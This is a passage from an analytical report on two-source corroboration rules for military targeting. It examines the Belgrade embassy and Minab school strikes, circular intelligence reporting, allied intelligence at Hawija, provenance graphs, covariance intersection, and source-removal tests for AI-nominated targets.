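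In the example with 50 shared errors, the share of approvals that are wrong depends heavily on the choice of second source. After the first source, 720 right nominations and 55 wrong ones remained. A second source that repeated the shared errors left 8.1 percent of approvals wrong. If the military instead used a source that could detect those errors and confirmed only 10 percent of the 55 wrong nominations, 5.5 wrong nominations would remain alongside 576 right ones. The wrong share would fall to 0.9 percent, and the military would lose the same number of real targets as with the other source.

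Schupbach also shows that eliminating a rival explanation supports a hypothesis more if the rival was plausible to begin with and fitted the existing evidence well. Analysts should therefore check the most likely innocent explanation first. If one in ten phones in a district has changed hands, checking who holds Karel's phone is more useful than checking for a second man with his exact name and age.

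His account assumes that the new observation would be nearly certain under one hypothesis and nearly impossible under the other. Intelligence is seldom that decisive. A blurred photograph might show a man who could be either cousin, and a childhood friend might lie to protect one of them. Analysts would need a likelihood ratio, or at least a rough judgment of how often the source would confirm the wrong man. The source must also be able to confirm real targets, since one that rejected everybody would never confirm the wrong man but would block every strike.

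The account may also apply only to a limited extent to agreement between models, a question *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) addresses. This matters if a military wants to use other software as its second source. A different algorithm could rule out a coding error in the first, but if both use the same phone register, neither can reveal that Karel gave his phone away.

The test's greatest weakness is that analysts can only rule out explanations they have thought of. To help them think of more, a military could record the kinds of people its software has wrongly selected, such as those using a militant's old phone, and require analysts to consider each kind before choosing a second source.

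## When several records repeat one error: Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026

In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in February 2026 US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Staff had reviewed both targets more than once, but in each case the reviews relied on records that repeated the same outdated information. People chose the Belgrade target without AI, while software reportedly recommended the Minab site, though how much that mattered is still disputed.

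### A street number in New Belgrade

The intended target in Belgrade was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA officers began considering it in March 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The fullest official account is *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the text of an explanation that Thomas Pickering, a US under secretary of state, gave the Chinese government that June. The CIA had the directorate's correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but GPS-guided bombs need coordinates.

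An intelligence officer in Washington tried to find the directorate's building using a US government map from 1997 and two local commercial maps from 1989 and 1996. None of them marked it, so the officer estimated where number 2 Bulevar Umetnosti would be. The officer knew the addresses of the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, which stood about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets.

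The method led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 meters from the directorate. Soldiers use this method in the field to find the approximate position of distant objects, and Pickering called it totally inappropriate for precision targeting.

On the night of 7 May, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 staff members. The United States had good reason to consider the directorate a military target, and the bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, but the building at the chosen coordinates was not the directorate.

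### Why the reviews agreed

Staff checked the coordinates against several military and intelligence databases, including a "no-hit list" of places to avoid. Every database still placed the embassy in Old Belgrade, which it had left in about 1996. According to Pickering, the databases "were not independently constructed", so the outdated address had spread from one to another. Checking another database therefore added no independent evidence.

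US European Command also checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against those that mapping analysts had put into a database. Pickering called this a "circular process" that could not uncover the original error. The check could have caught a typing mistake, but both sets of coordinates apparently came from the same estimate.

Satellite images were a separate source, but they could not rule out that the officer had picked the wrong building. Analysts saw an office building and no flags or seals, and an arms agency's headquarters would have looked much the same.

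The reviewers also did not know how weak the original evidence was. John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in July 1999 that the target folder had not described how the analyst located the building (Hamre 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He believed that senior officers would have questioned the technique if they had known about it. But they normally concentrated on a target's military value and the risk to civilians, and assumed that someone had already located the target correctly.

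Their confidence came partly from a good record. Hamre said this was the only one of about 900 targets that staff had misidentified during development. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because bombing the wrong warehouse might attract little attention, while bombing an embassy causes an immediate diplomatic crisis. Even if the record was accurate, it was weak evidence that staff had identified this target correctly, because, according to Pickering, nobody had used the technique to locate any of the others.

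The CIA was also inexperienced at selecting targets. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress the agency had selected only one in the whole campaign, according to Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*. Other agencies should have evaluated a target developed in Washington, but Pickering said that, by mistake, no one outside the Defense Department examined this one further.

These explanations come from the government that dropped the bombs, and Time reported that Beijing did not accept its apology. Pickering said investigators had found no evidence that anyone attacked the embassy on purpose.

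### The people who knew the right building

The Chinese embassy's new address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list. US officials had visited the building, and a 1997 report gave its address, but nobody had entered it in the targeting databases. The reviewers did not look for the address because they had no reason to wonder where the embassy was.

Looking up the directorate in the phone book would probably not have helped either, because at best it would have confirmed the street address, which was already correct. The error was in matching the address to a building, so catching it required someone who knew the street or a source that showed what stood at the coordinates.

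One intelligence officer knew something about the directorate's location and suspected that the target was the wrong building. He raised the question with working-level contacts and was still checking at the time of the strike, but missed calls and a lack of follow-up kept his doubts from reaching senior commanders.

A rule requiring two independent sources for a target's identity would have blocked the strike. The officer's estimate was the only evidence that this building was the directorate, and it was weak. To find a second source, staff would have needed someone who had seen the directorate's headquarters, and the officer who had doubts was an obvious person to ask. If the rule had also required staff to report contradictions, his objection would have stopped the approval until someone resolved it.

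Hamre proposed a simpler safeguard: describing in the target folder how staff had located the target. He also wanted a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries. Describing the method would probably have been enough in Belgrade, because the technique was plainly unsuitable. It would help less when staff use an ordinary method but the record is out of date.

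### The strike on Minab's school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab occupied a building that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Two US cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, according to a UN fact-finding mission cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

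The school had already started sending children home because of the war. According to Airwars (2026), an organization that records civilian deaths, many bereaved parents said that half an hour or less passed between the first notice that the school was closing and the strike. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* instead cites a provincial governor who said the strike happened at around 10:45.

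Published death tolls range from at least 165 to 182. In March, NPR reported at least 165 civilians killed (Michigan Public, 2026), the UN mission's chair said more than 168 (UN News, 2026), and Iranian officials said at least 175. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gave 182, which matches Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults.

On 9 April the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that Minab's prosecutor had lowered the death toll from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. By 8 October Airwars had identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children, and the UN mission reported the same two figures. These are probably the most reliable totals, although a UN communication in July still cited information that at least 168 people had died.

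### An old label in the target database

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency's "target coding" still labeled the school building as a military target.

Early accounts disagreed about what the military thought the school was. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area but could not say whether the military had mistaken the school for it. Listing the school as a factory would be an error of classification, while hitting it instead of the depot would be an error of identity or location. Later reporting points to a classification error, since it describes an old record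 that labeled the school's own site as a military facility.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's target database contains thousands of sites, each with an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this site. The New York Times reported that officers should check old entries against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

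The database also made updates difficult. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, the system, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office warned of long-standing problems. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database.

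An analyst noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool. That tool was not linked to the target database either, so the information never reached commanders. In a July 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine's office wrote that the school had "continued to be revalidated" as a military target despite the analyst's concerns. Rereading the old label could not show that the building's use had changed.

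The dates make the failure harder to explain.

| Date | Change or record | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A barrier separates the building from the base | The New York Times |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The building gains its own entrances | The Washington Post |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site | The Decoder |
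| About 2019 | Date of the imagery used for the strike, if it was seven years old | The Decoder, citing The New York Times |

If these dates are right, the old imagery should already have shown the barrier, the entrances and the play area, so its age alone does not explain the mistake. The military label was apparently older than the picture, and either nobody compared the two or nobody recognized what had changed. A newer image might not have helped an analyst who only wanted to confirm that the building was still standing.

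The Times found that watchtowers near the school had been removed, three public entrances opened and the walls painted blue and pink. A school can be hard to recognize from above, since a military base may also have a sports field, but these changes together were much better evidence than a sports field alone. An Associated Press analysis cited by KTNV likewise found that features visible from the air could have identified the school as civilian before the strike.

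### Warnings and optional checks

Commanders had reason to doubt the database even without the analyst's note. In early July, CNN reported that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said senior commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to provide targets at the start of the war, Cohen later reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

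It is unclear whether anyone ordered target vetting, the optional check on the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but that review may not have included vetting. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have had up-to-date vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale.

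Vetting would not necessarily have caught the error, because vetters who consulted only the target database would have found the same label. To catch it, they would have needed to compare images over time, search public information or find the 2019 note in the other tool.

The military appears to have had better practices available. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that US forces had in recent years improved their targeting by using multiple intelligence sources, having specialist teams advise on civilians, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. According to the Bloomberg investigation summarized by EconoTimes, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

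### The dispute over Maven

The first detailed accounts largely blamed people. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add that information to the database. He cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

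Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare images, but the sources did not know whether anyone had done so.

Bloomberg's later account gives Maven a larger role. Its sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that military records still labeled the school's site an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day of attacks. They also said some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

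The two accounts are mostly compatible. People could have left the wrong label in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of that label, and officers could then have trusted the recommendation too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but even then, that person could have relied too much on the software.

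They differ more about whether AI would have caught the error. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make it, because software can take in far more information than human analysts. Software with access to current imagery and the school's website might have detected the mismatch. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the system the military used recommended the site.

It is harder to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. If the building was already on an approved list, planners might have chosen it anyway. A slower process would have given them more time to check, but Kaine's letter describes reviewers revalidating the school as a target over years. The outdated record is therefore the better-supported cause, though Maven may have reduced the chance that someone would catch the error on the first day.

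Maven's recommendation could also have looked like corroboration to an officer who saw the military label in the database. If Maven relied on that label, its recommendation added no independent evidence that the target was military.

### The unpublished inquiry

The military knew early that it was probably responsible. Cohen reported that staff completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States had hit the school. Analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence in the third stage, but nobody had ordered that review by early July. A US official said a separate investigation had replaced the review, while one of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at once.

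A general from outside Central Command led the separate investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. The same official said the process had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Other sources said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, so only a few officers could read material that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the strikes continued.

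In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that publication would wait until after 3 November at the earliest. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry or announced a date.

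Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the account of what happened inside Central Command depends mainly on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their agencies. The findings could show which records the reviewers opened, when someone last compared the images, and whether the site was on the strike list before Maven recommended it.

### Testing two-source rules on both strikes

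Whether a two-source rule would have prevented these strikes depends on what it counted as a source.

| What the rule requires | Belgrade | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Two records that agree | Would have passed, because the coordinates on the data sheet matched the database | Would have passed if staff counted the label and Maven's recommendation separately |
| A record and a satellite image that agree | Would have passed, because the image showed a plausible office building | Would have passed if the analyst only checked that the building existed |
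| Two independent sources for each fact, of any age | Would have failed on identity | Could have passed on evidence from before the building became a school |
| Two independent and recent sources for each fact, with a duty to report contradictions | Would have failed | Would have failed |

The third rule could have failed at Minab even with good sources. Two former sailors who had never met might each have remembered the building as part of the naval base in 2012. Both would have been honest, independent and correct about that year, but neither would have known about the school, and only a limit on the age of evidence would have excluded their accounts.

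The strictest rule would have blocked the strike, because there could be no reliable, recent evidence that the school was a military facility. It would not necessarily have led anyone to the 2019 note. A duty to report contradictions already on file works only if staff can search the file, and the note was in an unconnected tool. But an analyst looking for evidence of a military facility could easily have found that the site was a school. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

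A rule limited to targets nominated by software would not have covered Belgrade, and planners could have argued that it did not cover Minab if people had put the site on the list years before Maven recommended it. It would be simpler to apply the rule to all fixed targets chosen in advance, however they got on the list.

Lack of time is a weaker objection to checking targets here than it was at Kunduz. The buildings could not move, and planners had prepared for a possible war with Iran for decades. If comparing a recent image with an older one took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare. Checking them at that speed would take about 57 hours of work a day, or roughly seven analysts. The checks could take much longer,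 since some images would be ambiguous and others would not exist.

Requiring two recent sources for the military use of every building would be much harder. Public information may reveal a school or an embassy but is unlikely to reveal a secret weapons workshop, so this rule would block many genuine targets. A more modest rule would require looking at a recent image and searching public sources for any civilian use of the exact location. This would probably have caught the error at Minab, and could have caught the one in Belgrade if someone had shown the building to people who knew the city.

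Neither requirement would help if commanders could easily waive it. At Minab, they reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old, so they might also have waived a two-source rule for the whole opening day. Requiring a separate waiver for each target would have made that harder.

Better databases would help too, but connecting them can spread errors. In Belgrade, an outdated address had spread through several databases, while at Minab an analyst's 2019 correction stayed in one tool. Copying the latest entry to every database might have saved the school, but if MARS or its successors did this, a mistaken entry would spread just as quickly. A safer system would keep both the old label and the analyst's note, flag the conflict, and block approval until someone had found out which was right.

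## Tracing the origins of fused intelligence

The reviewers of the Belgrade target could in principle have found out where each database got the embassy's old address, because people had copied it from one database to the next. Sources are much harder to trace once software has combined the data. An analyst who wants an independent source for a nomination needs to know what went into it, and fusion tends to lose that information.

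### How fusion hides dependence

An analyst who sees only a score cannot tell what evidence produced it, because many combinations of evidence produce the same score. If software rates a person at 85 out of 100, the number could come from one captured document or from a dozen weak signs, such as changes of address.

One record can also produce several reports. Suppose a signals unit intercepts a call between Karel's phone and a commander. A linguist writes up the conversation, a second analyst adds Karel to a chart of the commander's contacts, and a third uses the call to place Karel in a particular street. The file now holds three reports with different authors, dates and serial numbers, and all three are wrong if Karel's cousin made the call.

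One program's guess can become another program's data. According to The Washington Post, Israel's Gospel system used estimates from hundreds of predictive algorithms. The newspaper also reported that the military combined signals from sensors on drones, F-35 aircraft and underground seismic monitors with intercepted communications, phone numbers, chat groups and social media profiles. An analyst who searched this shared pool for a second source would mostly find records the software could already have used.

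Analysts could apparently still trace some of the intelligence to its origins. According to The Washington Post, an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information that had led to it. Senior commanders could not, and the reports they read did not distinguish algorithms from human sources. A commander who read two matching findings could not tell whether a person had confirmed the software's prediction or just passed it on.

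The results of strikes can create another loop. Klare reports that Maven can review damage assessments after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. Suppose the military bombs a house it has listed as a command post, and whoever writes the damage report copies that label from the target file, writing "command post destroyed". If software takes the report as evidence that the house was a command post, it will rate everyone who used to visit as more suspicious. Klare does not describe how Maven treats such labels.

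### Circular reporting before the Iraq war

Circular reporting is much older than this software. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies received reports from an allied service, widely identified as Italy's, that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an attempted purchase, which looked like confirmation from a second country. According to a US Senate committee's 2004 report, Washington learned in March 2003 that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents that the United States had given to UN nuclear inspectors. The inspectors found that the documents were forged.

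Britain made a similar claim about uranium from Africa and maintained that it had separate intelligence. An official British review accepted this in 2004. Countries that had not seen the intelligence had to either trust Britain's account of its sources or ignore a report that might have been independent.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended mostly on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that American military intelligence had distributed almost 100 reports from him. The German service that handled him gave US officials very little direct access to him. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

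Other informants seemed to support Curveball, but US military intelligence had already declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002. Analysts kept using that informant's reports because the warning did not reach everyone who relied on them. The note about the school in Minab similarly failed to reach everyone who needed it. Agencies therefore have to do more than label reports by origin; when they discover a bad source, they also have to find everything based on it.

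### Allied intelligence at Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group was making car bombs. Explosives stored inside blew up, destroying the surrounding industrial zone and part of a nearby residential district. At least 70 civilians died.

The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), set up by the Dutch government, reconstructed how the US-led coalition chose the target. A US targeting cell identified the car-bomb factory from four reports. The CIA then confirmed it using four human sources and warned about the residential neighborhood next to it. The origins of the four reports are blacked out in the US investigation file, and the commission could not find them by other means. Nobody outside the agencies can therefore tell whether the CIA's four sources were new witnesses or the people behind the original reports.

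Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, supplied most of the coalition's intelligence, and the Netherlands was not a member. Dutch officers in the coalition's air operations center in Qatar received "tearlines", the less secret parts of reports, which give the substance without identifying the source or method. American colleagues sometimes let them read a document in a corner. One officer recalled trying to judge the Americans' opinion of a target from their faces.

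The senior Dutch representative at US Central Command told the commission that the coalition required at least three separate intelligence sources before designating a target, and that he believed the Netherlands required two independent ones. He also described a working agreement not to question any intelligence that partners supplied: "Intel was intel and we trusted each other." This is one officer's recollection, but if he was right, the Dutch had agreed not to ask the questions they needed to check whether their own requirement was met.

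The Dutch military intelligence service had warned about the problem seven months before the strike. In an October 2014 memo, described in an addendum by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), the service's director concluded that Dutch staff at coalition headquarters could not see the underlying data. According to a related proposal that November, a better intelligence position would take dozens of full-time staff, several million euros and nine months to a year. The commission concluded that the Netherlands had judged the legality of its strikes on trust.

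Denmark was also outside Five Eyes, but it achieved more with a smaller change by sending an intelligence officer to the operations center from the start. A Danish defense academic told the commission that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because this officer had found the intelligence inadequate. A specialist can evidently recognize a weak report without knowing the source's name.

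Better tracing might not have prevented the deaths at Hawija. The sources seem to have been right that Islamic State used the warehouses for car bombs, but according to the commission, the agencies failed to notice how much explosive was inside. Four sources could agree that a site was a car-bomb factory without any of them knowing what it contained. Still, with access to the original reports, Dutch officers might have asked whether any of the sources had been inside. An Iraqi who had gathered intelligence in the town told the commission that only a few Islamic State members could enter the buildings, and that nobody else knew what was in them.

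The Netherlands relied on partners in the same way for a 2016 strike in Mosul. *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'*, a Dutch investigation report published in 2026, found that the intelligence available at the time had given the Netherlands no reason to doubt the target. It also found that civilians lived in the building, which was not a legitimate target, and that the coalition had wrongly treated two adjoining buildings as one. A country that receives only the conclusion will often have no reason to doubt it, because it cannot see the evidence that would raise doubts.

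### A provenance graph for one nomination

A provenance graph contains every record in a file, with an arrow from each record to anything that someone made from it. An analyst follows the arrows backward to find the earlier records an item came from. If two items came from the same record, an error in that record could have affected both. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for recording provenance in 2013.

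The table shows a graph for a version of Karel's file, with one row for each item that an analyst might offer as evidence.

| Item | Made directly from | Original records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Call report: Karel spoke to a commander | The intercepted call and the phone register | Call, register |
| Contact chart: Karel is in the commander's circle | The call report | Call, register |
| Ally's report: Karel is an associate of the commander | The contact chart, which the ally received last month | Call, register |
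| House report: Karel is at home | The phone's location, drone video and the phone register | Location, video, register |
| Software's nomination | The call report, the contact chart, the ally's report and the phone's location | Call, location, register |
| Informant's report: Karel is a member | A conversation with someone who knows Karel | Informant |

The last column shows that four of the six items depend on one call and five depend on one entry in the phone register, even though the middle column looks fairly varied. The ally's report is circular, since the ally is only repeating what it received. The informant is independent of everything else in the file but can only confirm that Karel is a member. The file contains no independent evidence that Karel has the phone.

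A common ancestor does not always matter. Nearly every item in a military's files depends on the same clocks and map grid, which are seldom wrong by enough to affect a strike. An old phone register is much more likely to be wrong. An analyst can use the graph to find shared records that might cause errors, but someone still has to judge how reliable each one is.

The graph also needs to show which records the software used, not just which ones it could access. Otherwise, if the software can search the whole pool, every record there is potentially an ancestor of every nomination, and no source inside the pool would qualify as independent. A system built on fixed rules can list exactly which records it used, but for a complex model the list may include thousands of records that each changed the score slightly.

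### What US sourcing standards require

US intelligence agencies already have rules that would help build such a graph. The ODNI directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires numbered endnotes whenever a judgment depends on a source. Each endnote must identify the originator and include a unique identifier for finding the source. Analysts should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. They also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access, its possible bias, the age of its information and the risk of deception.

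A reader could use these endnotes to trace the contact chart back to the call report and discover that they are the same evidence, though a program could do it faster. ODNI has published a technical specification for storing citations as data, partly to make intelligence easier to trace. It has also issued a supplement to the directive for publicly and commercially available information. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, an official describes the supplement as the first of several necessary updates.

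The directive was not designed to enforce a corroboration rule, and it leaves out several things that one would need.

- It does not require anyone to check whether two cited sources are independent. It only "strongly encourages" a summary statement, which should cover which sources meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.
- An endnote names the agency that issued a report, but not necessarily the informant behind it. Two agencies could each cite the same person.
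- Its definition of a source includes an entire database. An analyst could cite the pool, which would be accurate and almost useless.
- It applies only to types of analytic product that the agencies designate, so a target file may not be among them.
- In urgent military operations, analysts can supply the sourcing up to 30 days after the product. By then, the strike may be long over.

The directive also places the endnotes before the tearline version of a report, where an ally who receives only the tearline may not see them. This protects informants, whose lives may depend on secrecy. An agency could tell allies more by assigning each source a code that stays the same in every report. The Dutch could then have counted the distinct sources at Hawija without learning who they were. But someone who collected enough reports with the same code might work out who the source is.

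ODNI's *ICD 203*, a separate set of analytic standards, calls for analysts to describe the quality of their data and methods as well as their sources. Read broadly, this would cover the software that nominates a target. But an analyst could describe a model's general accuracy without listing the records behind a particular nomination.

### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers who combine position reports from several sensors have a mathematical version of the same problem. Suppose a ship's radar estimates an aircraft's position along a line with a variance of 100 square meters. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is about 10 meters. A second ship reports a position with the same variance. If the errors are independent, the standard formula for combining them is:

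1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two reports, and P is the variance of the combined estimate. If both variances are 100, P is 50, and the typical error falls to about 7 meters.

Now suppose the second ship has no radar contact and is repeating what the first ship sent it. The combined position is the same as the original, so its variance is still 100, but the formula gives 50. If the report returned by enough routes to be counted ten times, the formula would give a variance of 10 and a typical error of about 3 meters, although nobody had measured anything new. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that wrongly treating estimates as independent makes the result overconfident, and lists reusing an old map as one way this can happen.

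Engineers could avoid this by recording which sensor supplied what. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that this often fails because, in a network of vehicles that process their own measurements and exchange the results in every direction, it quickly becomes impossible to know which sensor originally extracted which information.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a solution in 1997, called covariance intersection. It gives the two reports weights that add up to one:

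1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The weight ω (omega) is between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose the value that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. The combined position, x, uses the same weights:

x = P × [ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂]

When both variances are 100, any ω gives P = 100. The table compares this with the true variance of the average of the two positions, which depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

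| Correlation between the errors | True variance | Standard formula | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 (a copy) | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Covariance intersection never understates the error, however correlated the reports are, as long as the variances of the original reports are not too small. But it also ignores the benefit of a second sensor that is independent, so *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's estimates pessimistic. If one report has a variance of 100 and the other 400, the method uses only the first, while the standard formula would correctly give a variance of 80 if the reports were independent.

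Covariance intersection, which combines estimates without knowing how their errors are correlated, does better when the sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose one radar has a variance of 25 from north to south and 400 from east to west, and a second radar has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of about 47 in each direction, which is much better overall than either radar alone. If the reports were known to be independent, the combined variance would be about 24.

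Engineers can recover more of the benefit if they know part of the correlation. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) reports that methods for completely unknown correlation are mature, while researchers are still working on several cases of partial knowledge. Most intelligence files are cases of partial knowledge, because analysts usually know where some of the reports came from.

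### Why the formula cannot establish identity

Covariance intersection could help locate a target, but it does not carry over directly to identifying someone, because it assumes that both reports are estimates of the same quantity. If a phone's location is accurate to within 10 meters and Karel's cousin is carrying it, the formula will give a sensible position for the cousin. It has no term for the possibility that the report is about another man.

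An analyst also cannot average two identities, since there is no midpoint between Karel and his cousin, but can average probabilities. Suppose there is initially a 50 percent chance that the man is Karel, and either of two reports alone would raise it to 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. Treating the reports as independent gives odds of 81 to 1, or about 99 percent. A cautious rule similar to covariance intersection would give each report half the weight and leave the probability at 90 percent.

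This prevents double counting, but the 90 percent might be wrong. Engineers can measure a radar's error by testing it against aircraft whose positions they know, but a military rarely has such a test for how often a phone register identifies the wrong man in a particular town during a war. The cautious rule will still give 90 percent even if the real figure is 60.

The cautious rule also never produces more confidence than the stronger of the two reports. Under this rule, a childhood friend who recognized Karel independently, and was equally sure, would add nothing. A corroboration rule is meant to give weight to that kind of evidence, so it needs to distinguish the friend's report from a copy of the phone register, which is possible only by knowing where each report came from.

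### Holding a source back

A military that cannot trace which sources its software used can withhold a source from it, such as the reports of one network of informants, both during training and when the software searches for targets. The military could then use those reports to check the software's nominations. AI developers do something similar when they test a model on data left out of its training.

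The military does not necessarily waste an informant's report by withholding it from the software. Under Bayes' rule, a confirming report raises the odds that the target is valid by the same factor whether the software weighs it correctly before the nomination or an analyst adds it afterward.

Without the withheld source, the software is less accurate because it fails to nominate some people. Informants might be the only source on a fighter who never uses a phone, and without their reports his score would stay below the threshold. The software may also miss patterns that appear only when it combines informants' reports with other data. Analysts could still nominate such people themselves, but that would take more work. The loss of accuracy should be smaller if the military withholds a source that is better at confirming a target than at finding one, such as a camera that shows faces clearly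 but covers only a few streets.

Keeping the source separate is difficult. An informant whom one agency withholds from the pool may also talk to a second agency, which adds his claims to it. His old accusations may have shaped the labels developers used for training, and staff may have included his information in summaries without mentioning him. The agency would need a fairly good provenance record to know that his information was absent.

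Agencies already keep their most sensitive sources out of shared databases, so some held-back evidence probably exists now. But a source too secret for those databases may also be too secret for the person who certifies independence. If that person has to take the agency's word, the military is in the same position as the Dutch at Hawija.

### Running the software again without a source

Analysts can run a removal test without withholding any source in advance. They delete a source from the software's inputs, run the software again and check whether it still nominates the target. If it does, the nomination did not depend on that source, which makes the source a better candidate for corroboration. If it doesn't, the source and the nomination are largely the same evidence, and an analyst should not count both.

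What analysts delete can change the result. Suppose the software nominates anyone who scores at least 80, and analysts test Karel's file from the earlier table. The scores are invented.

| Deleted before the second run | Karel's score | Still nominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | Yes |
| The call report | 89 | Yes |
| The contact chart | 88 | Yes |
| The ally's report | 90 | Yes |
| The intercepted call and everything made from it | 46 | No |
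| The phone register and everything made from it | None, because nothing links the phone to Karel | No |

If an analyst deleted the reports one at a time, the nomination would seem robust because the remaining reports would repeat the deleted one. To find how much the nomination depends on the original record, the analyst has to delete that record and everything derived from it together. The removal test therefore needs a provenance graph to identify the related records before it can measure how much they affected the score.

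The computing need not be a serious obstacle. Deleting each of the 179 data sources in US Central Command's version of Maven in turn, for 1,000 nominations, would take 179,000 runs, or about 50 hours on one computer at one second per run. Fifty computers could finish in an hour. Testing every pair of sources would take 89 times as long, so analysts would probably test only pairs they suspected of sharing an error. If the system includes a language model, its answers may vary between runs, so analysts would need to repeat each test before attributing a change to the missing source.

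Training data is a bigger problem. If an informant's accusations helped to train the model, deleting his reports from Karel's file does not remove what the model learned from them. Developers would have to train another version without his accusations. They could do this in advance for a few important sources, but doing it for every informant who supplied a label would be impractical.

Removal tests also make some good nominations look bad. If the only evidence against a real fighter is one excellent photograph, deleting it will end the nomination. The photograph may still be accurate, but the military needs a second source.

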